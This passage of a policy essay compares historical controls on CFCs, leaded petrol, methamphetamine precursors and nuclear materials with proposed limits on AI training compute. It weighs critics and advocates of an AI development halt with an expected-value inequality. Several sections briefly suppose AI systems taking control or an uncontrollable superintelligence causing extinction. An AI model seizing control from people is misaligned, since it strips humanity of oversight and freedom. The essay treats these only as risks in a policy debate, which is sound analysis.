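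Governments could then tighten the treaty as they learned more. Three expert panels, on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics, report to them every four years. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) combines their findings in documents such as the *Synthesis of the 2022 assessment reports of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2023). A two-thirds vote can speed up the timetable for a gas already on the list, and the change binds every member. Adding a new gas requires an amendment that each country has to ratify. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996.

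Many members of the technology panel and its committees came from companies that used the chemicals. Electronics engineers, for example, had worked out how to clean circuit boards with water, or how to solder them so that they did not need cleaning. Scott says planners leave out this kind of practical knowledge. The panel also assessed requests for exemptions, so people with asthma could keep using CFC inhalers until companies had developed CFC-free ones.

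Poorer countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and since 1991 a Multilateral Fund has spent more than $4 billion on their extra costs. UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) reports that the fund supported national ozone offices in 143 countries. It also reports that by 2011 consumption of ozone-depleting substances had fallen by about 98 percent worldwide and over 87 percent in developing countries. The worldwide figure has since passed 99 percent.

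The ozone layer recovers much more slowly, because the gases last for decades. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the layer should return to its 1980 state by around 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world, if current policies continue.

The phase-out of CFCs created a black market in the mid-1990s. Rich countries had stopped making CFCs, but Russia and many developing countries still produced them, and millions of Americans owned cars whose air conditioners needed them. Smugglers brought them in, often labelled as recycled. Customs officials in Miami ranked the trade second only to illegal drugs by value, and commonly cited estimates of the worldwide trade went as high as 38,000 tonnes a year. Bournay, Heberlein and colleagues call this trade a side effect in their treaty overview,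 which the Multilateral Fund paid for. The trade shrank as the old cars wore out and as donor countries paid Russia to close its CFC factories.

Cheating returned later. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. The scientists had detected the problem by sampling the air, so they didn't need to enter factories or rely on declarations.

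The replacements had their own side effect. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) don't deplete ozone, but a kilogram of a common one warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Governments first proposed adding HFCs to the treaty in 2009 and agreed to it in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. WMO reports that 164 parties have ratified the amendment and expects it to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

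CFCs are strong greenhouse gases too, so replacing them with HFCs still reduced warming overall. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from an environmental policy institute, estimates that cutting all these gases will avoid 0.5 to 1 °C of warming by mid-century. The institute campaigns for such measures, but even a much smaller figure would mean the treaty's main unplanned effect on the climate was good.

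### Lead in petrol

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors who later helped develop CFCs, found in 1921 that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped it from igniting unevenly in an engine. Only a few companies ever made the additive. Several of their workers died of lead poisoning in 1924, and public health experts warned about the exhaust, but a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban. By the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead.

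The American phase-out started because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers fitted to most new models from 1975 to reduce smog. Petrol stations therefore had to offer unleaded fuel. This gave health researchers an unplanned experiment. In a national survey between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent, closely following the fall in the amount of lead refiners used. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in each gallon by more than 90 percent by January 1986.

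Refiners could make suitable petrol without lead, but many needed new equipment. The EPA let a refinery that cut lead early sell its unused allowance to a slower one, which lowered the total cost and gave small refineries more time. Carmakers gave new models a narrow filler pipe that the nozzle for leaded petrol did not fit. But leaded petrol was cheaper, and surveys in the early 1980s found that more than one in ten drivers of these cars used it anyway. Some owners of older cars feared that unleaded petrol would damage their engines, but such damage turned out to be rare in ordinary driving.

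The worst side effect came from MTBE, an additive that some refiners used to replace lead. It leaked from underground tanks and polluted groundwater, and California banned it starting in 2004. This was a failure of foresight, but a state could correct it without bringing back lead.

Poorer countries took much longer to stop using leaded petrol. When UNEP began a campaign against it in 2002, the United States, China and India had already stopped, but Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* reports that 117 countries were still using it less than twenty years before the end. Algeria sold the last of its stock in July 2021. By then a single British factory had been supplying the additive for road fuel for years. In 2010 its owner, Innospec, admitted bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to protect its sales. A market with one supplier is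 easy to monitor, but that supplier has more to lose from a ban than anyone else.

UNEP estimates that the end of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and saves the world economy $2.44 trillion. According to East Coast Radio's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, the dollar figure comes from a 2010 study led by scientists at a Californian university. Such totals extend results from a few well-studied countries to the whole world. Blood tests are stronger evidence. The average blood lead level in young American children has fallen by more than 90 percent since the late 1970s, though removing lead from paint and food cans also contributed.

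### Methamphetamine ingredients

Illegal methamphetamine makers need an ingredient that is also found in cold medicines. Producing it takes a large factory, and Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* listed only four countries with such a factory: Germany, the Czech Republic, India and China. In 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) acted against American companies selling the ingredients to illegal laboratories. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that agents seized more than 25 tonnes from three companies between May and December.

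Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied the consequences in California. They looked for sudden changes after the DEA cut off the supply, using official records of drug prices and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, arrests, and drug tests on arrestees. They also checked records for other drugs, because if heroin and cocaine admissions had fallen too, the cause might have been something broader than the raids.

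*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a review of 26 studies, describes a period in which the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Hospital admissions for methamphetamine fell by 50 percent and treatment admissions by 35 percent, while hospital admissions for cannabis, heroin and cocaine did not change. Methamphetamine use fell by 55 percent among people the police arrested. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

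Most of this did not last. The price was back to normal within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen. If hospital admissions halved at once and then recovered at a steady rate over 18 months, the total saving was

0.5 × 18 / 2 = 4.5 months' worth of admissions.

That is a large benefit from one operation, but much smaller than the initial fall suggests. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, had already warned against judging such controls by the size of their initial effect. They were also less sure about the effect in 1995. Drug tests on people arrested in San Diego and other western cities showed a clear fall, but the government price series they used showed no rise, perhaps because the increase was brief. A new federal rule on the same ingredients took effect that August, so nobody can fully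 separate its effect from that of the raids.

Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia's conclusion that the 1995 action succeeded because so few companies supplied the ingredients, and that it would be hard to repeat against cocaine or heroin. It was hard to repeat even against methamphetamine. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states passed laws restricting sales of cold medicines. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimated that these laws reduced the number of illegal laboratories by 36 percent but found no evidence that people used less methamphetamine. It also describes how each earlier federal rule had led producers to sources that the rule did not cover.

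By then producers in Mexico were replacing the American laboratories. Giommoni and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found the state laws at least doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, but imports cancelled 62 to 83 percent of the effect on its price. Some of this shift would probably have happened anyway, since Mexican groups were already large suppliers. NewsNation's *DEA* quotes an official saying that two Mexican cartels now make nearly all the methamphetamine sold in the United States, and that it is purer than ever. Something similar may have happened in the Czech Republic. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found more organised crime there in a trade that small producers used to run.

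Under the controls on methamphetamine ingredients, Americans with a cold still have to ask for some medicines at the counter, show identification and sign a register. Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, think the controls were probably justified at first. Producers could adapt but lawful buyers could not, so the continuing burden may have offset much of the early benefit.

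### Nuclear materials

The United States proposed a far more sweeping control before any other country had the bomb. In March 1946, advisers including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspectors could never reliably police national atomic industries. They recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added that no country could veto the punishment of violators, and that America would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

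The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons before any controls, the reverse of the plan's order. It was also unwilling to let foreigners inspect its territory or to give up its veto. The plan failed in the Security Council. It required a rival to open its country while the only nuclear power kept its weapons, and it depended on trust that the two governments lacked.

American officials also saw uranium as a chokepoint. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed high-grade uranium was scarce and tried to buy up the known supply. He thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. It took four years, and prospectors soon found uranium in many countries.

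The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was a more modest bargain. It recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a nuclear device before 1967. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

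Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to make sure nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A government declares what material it has and where. Inspectors compare its records with their own measurements, seal containers, and leave cameras running between visits. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 such checks at over 1,300 sites in 190 states.

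After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a voluntary additional agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared work. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* explains that they can enter a location with 24 hours' notice, and sometimes only two hours'. The agency has concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states is in peaceful use, according to a 2026 statement by EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The IAEA is still evaluating 63 other states that have signed the agreement.

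In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed low. Bombs are expensive, and the United States had promised to protect allies such as Germany and Japan. Kennedy also had a reason to stress the danger, because he wanted support for a nuclear test ban. But the treaty's inspections made it easier for a country to go without nuclear weapons, since it could check that its neighbours were doing the same.

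The main side effect is a lasting division between states. The five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century after promising to negotiate disarmament, and more than 70 other countries have joined a separate treaty that bans them. Inspection is also unequal. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) notes that the IAEA's conclusions about the five cover only material at ten selected sites. The arrangement would be hard to change because amending the original treaty requires the approval of all five.

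The system needs constant access, and force can end that access. Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States attacked three. The IAEA (2026) reported that its inspectors stopped work in Iran when the attacks began, and again in February 2026 because of renewed fighting. The head of the IAEA (2026) told its board that by June they had managed only one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power station. The UK government (2026) said that month that the agency could not verify material that included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The bombing damaged Iran's programme, but it also left inspectors knowing less about where the material was. Bombing data centres under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could cause the same problem with chips.

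### Which features go with limited side effects

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Lead in petrol | Methamphetamine ingredients | Nuclear materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | A handful, and finally one | Factories in four countries, but many resellers | Many mines, but few states with the most sensitive plants |
| Substitutes | Good, though some warm the climate | Good, once refiners had invested | New sources of ingredients, which yield the same drug | Other fuels for electricity, and alliances for security |
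| What officials measure | Gases that anyone can sample in the air | Lead in fuel and blood | Sales of listed products, while producers change sources | Declared material, with a risk of hidden sites |
| Consent | Every country joined, and poorer ones got help | National laws with wide support | Little from shoppers, none from traffickers | Nearly all states, on unequal terms |
| Revision | Regular reports and votes | Scheduled reductions | New rules after producers adapted | New checks after crises, but a fixed treaty |
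| Result | Production down by about 99 percent | No road use since 2021 | A large fall in use that faded within 18 months | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Main side effects | Smuggling and some extra warming | Polluted groundwater, costs for refiners and drivers | Lasting rules for shoppers, more production by cartels | Two classes of state, permanent inspection |

All four controls began when there were few important producers, so the small number of producers cannot explain why their side effects differed. It made the controls take effect quickly, most clearly in the methamphetamine raids. Of the features on the list, this is the one AI compute shares most fully, although the number of chip owners matters as well as the number of chip makers.

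Substitutes mattered more, and their effect depended on whom they served. Hardly anybody wanted CFCs or lead for their own sake, and refrigerators without CFCs still kept food cold, just as cars still ran on unleaded petrol. A new source of methamphetamine ingredients, by contrast, gave buyers the drug that the control was supposed to keep from them. Better training methods and distillation are more like that new source, because they can produce the dangerous model that a compute limit is meant to prevent. Small specialised models could serve some lawful users as unleaded petrol served drivers, but they would not satisfy a company or a government that wants the most capable system it can build.

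The two controls with the mildest side effects, those on lead and CFCs, also had a measure that stayed valid. A gram of lead is as poisonous now as it was in 1975, and a kilogram of a given CFC does about as much damage as it did then, so growing potency never forced officials to control smaller and smaller quantities. Better training methods, however, keep making each operation of compute more effective. This makes compute a less stable measure than even nuclear material, since the amount needed for a bomb changes slowly.

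Controls that had consent and were regularly revised also had milder side effects, though good substitutes may partly explain both the consent and the revision. Governments agreed on ozone more easily once chemical companies had something else to sell. Still, the Multilateral Fund brought in countries that would otherwise have had little reason to join, and the panels kept exemptions and timetables close to what engineers could manage. American chip controls have neither China's consent nor a regular timetable for revision. The EU's compute thresholds have more consent, because elected governments and a parliament passed the law. The draft treaty provides for technical reviews, but its threat of force against countries outside it makes it much less voluntary than the Montreal Protocol.

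Four hand-picked cases cannot establish a rule. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and four cases can show at most four of them. Famous controls also tend to be ones that worked or failed dramatically. The pattern is less clear in the larger set that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed. Of 37 measures against drug ingredients, they judged 14 effective. One of these was a 2006 American rule on a chemical used to make cocaine, after which the share of Americans who had used the drug in the past year fell by 32 percent and barely recovered over eight years. Cocaine production in Colombia fell during part of that period, so the rule may not explain the whole decline. Still, it was judged effective even though traffickers had not consented to it and their customers still wanted the drug.

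## The comparison with leaving AI development uncontrolled

The controls on CFCs and lead caused smuggling and polluted groundwater, but these harms seem small compared with a thinner ozone layer and decades more of lead in children's blood. Controls on compute should likewise be judged against what would happen without them. A few companies already direct a technology that is changing how people work, what they know and who has power over them. Critics who use Scott against controls can make it sound as if nobody is redesigning society without them, but Scott himself said that large firms simplify as heavily as states.

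### High-tech modernism

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade compare machine-learning algorithms with the bureaucracies Scott described. Both sort people into categories so that an organisation can act on them. Farrell and Fourcade call the newer, digital way of sorting "high-tech modernism". It partly replaces the old files and forms and partly builds on them.

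Their clearest example is American credit. Until the 1970s lenders routinely judged borrowers by sex, race or marital status, or refused loans across whole districts where most residents were poor and Black. This last practice, known as redlining, was visible on a map, and the people it harmed could see that they had a common complaint. After the law forbade open discrimination, lenders turned to individual risk scores. Machine learning later added much weaker signals, such as the average battery level of a borrower's phone. Someone refused a loan because of such a signal will probably never learn why, or find the other people refused for the same reason.

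Scott's objection to planners who threw away local detail fits these systems poorly, because algorithms keep a great deal of it. Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand groups and moves them between groups as their choices change. *High Modernism made our world* (Farrell, 2024) adds that large language models do not follow fixed rules of the kind Scott distrusted, although they do not have metis either. It leaves open whether these models will ease the problems Scott described or make them worse.

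People lose the chance to object. A Tanzanian farmer knew who had moved him, whereas a user of a social network rarely knows how its algorithm has classified her, or that the company chose to maximise the time she spends scrolling. But companies have much less power to coerce than Scott's planners had, because they cannot send soldiers and their customers can usually leave. Farrell and Fourcade also interpret these systems without measuring the harm. Some of the human judgments that algorithms replaced were worse.

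A compute limit would not affect most of this anyway. Training a credit-scoring model takes far less compute than even the smallest amount the draft treaty would monitor. Rules on how lenders may use such scores would address the problem much more directly.

### Missing office jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if their growth from 2005 to 2019 had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes the figure from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps people put out of work by AI. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the shortfall comes from employers not hiring people, rather than from layoffs.

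The best evidence that AI is involved comes from a comparison between industries. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021. Across the whole economy, the share hardly changed. But the average since 2021 includes the pandemic hiring boom, and the researchers warn that the end of the boom and higher interest rates may explain part of the gap.

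More recent figures show white-collar hiring improving. Professional and business services accounted for about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs the country added in October, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026). Openings in finance and insurance rose by 162,000 that month, and layoffs stayed near a historic low, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026). One good month doesn't reverse a three-year decline, but it makes a steady replacement of office workers by AI look less likely.

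AI may be affecting pay more than jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, ranks 321 occupations by their exposure to AI, using records of what people do with Anthropic's models. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the others, with no detectable change in employment. The method assumes that nothing else affected the exposed occupations at the same time, which is hard to check for a period of high inflation.

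AI is plausibly changing office work, but nobody has established how much of the change it has caused. Under a cap on training, companies could still use existing models to automate entry-level tasks. But a cap would delay models that can do more senior work, and Scher and colleagues count time to deal with mass unemployment among the benefits of a halt. Governments also have less restrictive options. Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on the economy, wants to spend some of the gains from AI on new jobs in care, education and public services.

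### Toner and the two threats to an open future

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, thinks both sides of the argument about controls tend to overlook half the danger. *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025) borrows its terms from Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies*, which came out in the same year as Scott's book. Postrel contrasted dynamism, a world of constant experiment and competition, with stasis, a world engineered for stability and control.

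Toner sees a preference for stasis in parts of the AI safety community. Her examples include the belief that fewer leading AI projects would be safer, efforts to keep powerful models in few hands, and the 2023 push to license the training of frontier models. But she doesn't conclude that governments should leave AI alone. If AI systems took control, or a few people used them to seize it, everyone else would lose the freedom to experiment. She thinks averting these risks is only a start, because "if we handle them by massively concentrating power, we haven't succeeded."

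She admits she has no full solution. The measures she favours include transparency, protection for whistleblowers, independent audits and openly released models, with some caution about releases at the frontier. California's reporting duties fit these measures, but the draft treaty's list of approved training methods does not. Both rely on a compute threshold, so the danger to an open future comes mainly from what officials may do once a developer crosses it.

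### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general argument for strong control in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it, unless that civilisation is far better than ours at preventing misuse.

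Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anybody could make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use one. Punishing them afterwards would not save the cities they attacked, so the authorities would have to stop every attempt in advance. Toner quotes his conclusion that this would take "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some cases would have to be in place before the technology was invented. She notes that it is unclear how far he was recommending this.

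AI does not fit the example as long as training a frontier model takes a large data centre. But Scher and colleagues warn that if methods keep improving at the historical rate, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable even if it were possible, and they want to restrict research partly to avoid needing surveillance on the scale Bostrom describes.

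Toner has three objections to reasoning from black balls. She thinks humanity is probably doomed anyway if such inventions are real. People who worry about them also seem to ignore the damage their remedies would do if the urn held no black ball. And many inventions may be dark grey, meaning that their danger depends on how society is organised, so treating them all as black would be a mistake.

### Resilience or a halt

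In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most restrictions on who may have powerful AI. They expect AI to spread through society much as electricity did, with people staying in control of it. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that restrictions would have to keep tightening as training gets cheaper. Restrictions would also leave many services dependent on the same few models. An attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it in every service that used that model, much as computer worms exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

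They would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to limit the harm when something goes wrong. Early-warning systems, stronger cyber defences, legal protection for researchers and compulsory accident reporting would help however AI develops. They also favour competition and open models, but concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they say governments should pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, restates the thesis and explains why it is hard to find a middle ground with people who expect superintelligence soon. They are expanding the original essay into a book for 2027.

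Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than defending against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers could have the advantage for a time first. On concentrated power, they fear that one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence if there is no halt.

Their main argument is that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent that year. These are personal judgments, and most survey respondents gave a chance below 10 percent. The estimates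 show that the fear is common enough among experts to take seriously, but they don't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

### The comparison as an inequality

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe without the control, and r the share of that chance which the control would remove. Let L be the loss if the catastrophe happened, and S the expected harm from side effects, in the same units as L. The expected loss is p × L without the control and p × (1 − r) × L + S with it, so the control is better when

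p × r × L > S.

An invented example is a ten-year limit on training that might prevent the deaths of all 8 billion people. About 60 million people die each year. If the forbidden models would have saved 5 percent of those people, the limit leads to 30 million deaths over the decade. If enforcing it also adds a 0.25 percent chance of a lasting world dictatorship, and that would be as bad as extinction, this adds the equivalent of 20 million deaths, so S is 50 million.

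The money matters little in this comparison. American regulators value a saved life at roughly $10 million, so if the owners of American AI data centres lost an entire $500 billion investment, the loss would be equivalent to 50,000 lives.

| p | r | Expected lives saved (p × r × L) | Side effects (S) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 160 million | 50 million | Control |
| 10% | 5% | 40 million | 50 million | No control |
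| 10% | 20% | 160 million | 200 million | No control |
| 1% | 20% | 16 million | 50 million | No control |

Scott's critique is about r and S. If developers get around the limit, or researchers stop telling inspectors what they know, r falls and the second row applies. If officials have overlooked a large side effect, as the people who tested DDT did, the third row applies. In the example, a chance of dictatorship slightly above 2 percent would be a large enough side effect. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions might even make catastrophes more likely, in which case r would be negative and no value of p could justify the control.

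Scott's examples of failed farms and dying forests are not evidence about whether a superintelligent AI would kill people, so his critique cannot settle p or L. His doubts about expert prediction apply equally to experts who predict that AI will be safe, so they give no clear reason to lower p. Even a high p, such as 10 percent, justifies a halt only if the halt removes enough of the risk. Scher and colleagues believe that their proposed halt would work if governments adopted it now, but warn that new training methods could weaken it.

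Toner's objections also fit into the inequality. If black balls would doom us even with a control, r is close to zero. A control's side effects occur whether or not the urn holds a black ball. And if a danger depends on how society is organised, better institutions could lower p without the control.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this whole way of deciding. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, but they see no comparable record or precise model for AI catastrophe, and the estimates they discuss often differ by orders of magnitude. One partial answer is to turn the inequality round and ask how large p would have to be:

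p > S / (r × L) = 50 million / (0.2 × 8 billion) ≈ 3 percent.

People who cannot agree on p may still agree on whether it is above or below 3 percent. But that threshold depends on guesses about r and S, and it rises to 12.5 percent if r is 5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead choose policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Reporting duties come close to passing that test. A worldwide halt would do great harm if the danger were not real, but leaving AI development uncontrolled would do just as much if it were.

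### Irreversibility, unequal costs and consent

In an expected-value calculation, a 10 percent chance of losing everyone counts the same as the certain loss of 800 million people. But humanity could recover from losing 800 million people, and it could not recover from losing everyone. Scott advised planners to prefer steps they can undo, and building a superintelligence that nobody can control would be about as hard to undo as anything people could do. His advice therefore counts against uncontrolled development as well as permanent controls, and it favours a limit that expires unless governments renew it.

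Some people would also include in L everyone who might have lived in the future. L then becomes so large that even a tiny risk seems to justify any control, however oppressive. A permanent dictatorship would make S enormous in the same way, so counting future people does not automatically favour a halt.

Adding up harms also hides who suffers them. Everyone would gain from a lower risk of extinction, but a small cloud company in Jakarta or a student whose subject became illegal would give up much more for it than most people. Without controls, the owners of AI companies take most of the profits, while any loss of entry-level jobs falls on young graduates. Governments can reduce such differences, as they did when they paid poorer countries to give up CFCs, but only if somebody first works out who is losing.

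Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it is unclear how anyone would quantify a violation of this principle. The principle is weaker where one person's freedom endangers others, since nobody asked the public to accept even a small chance of extinction in exchange for better models. Late in 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. At present, a company does not need public support to train a larger model, and the United States and China would not need it to start the draft treaty.
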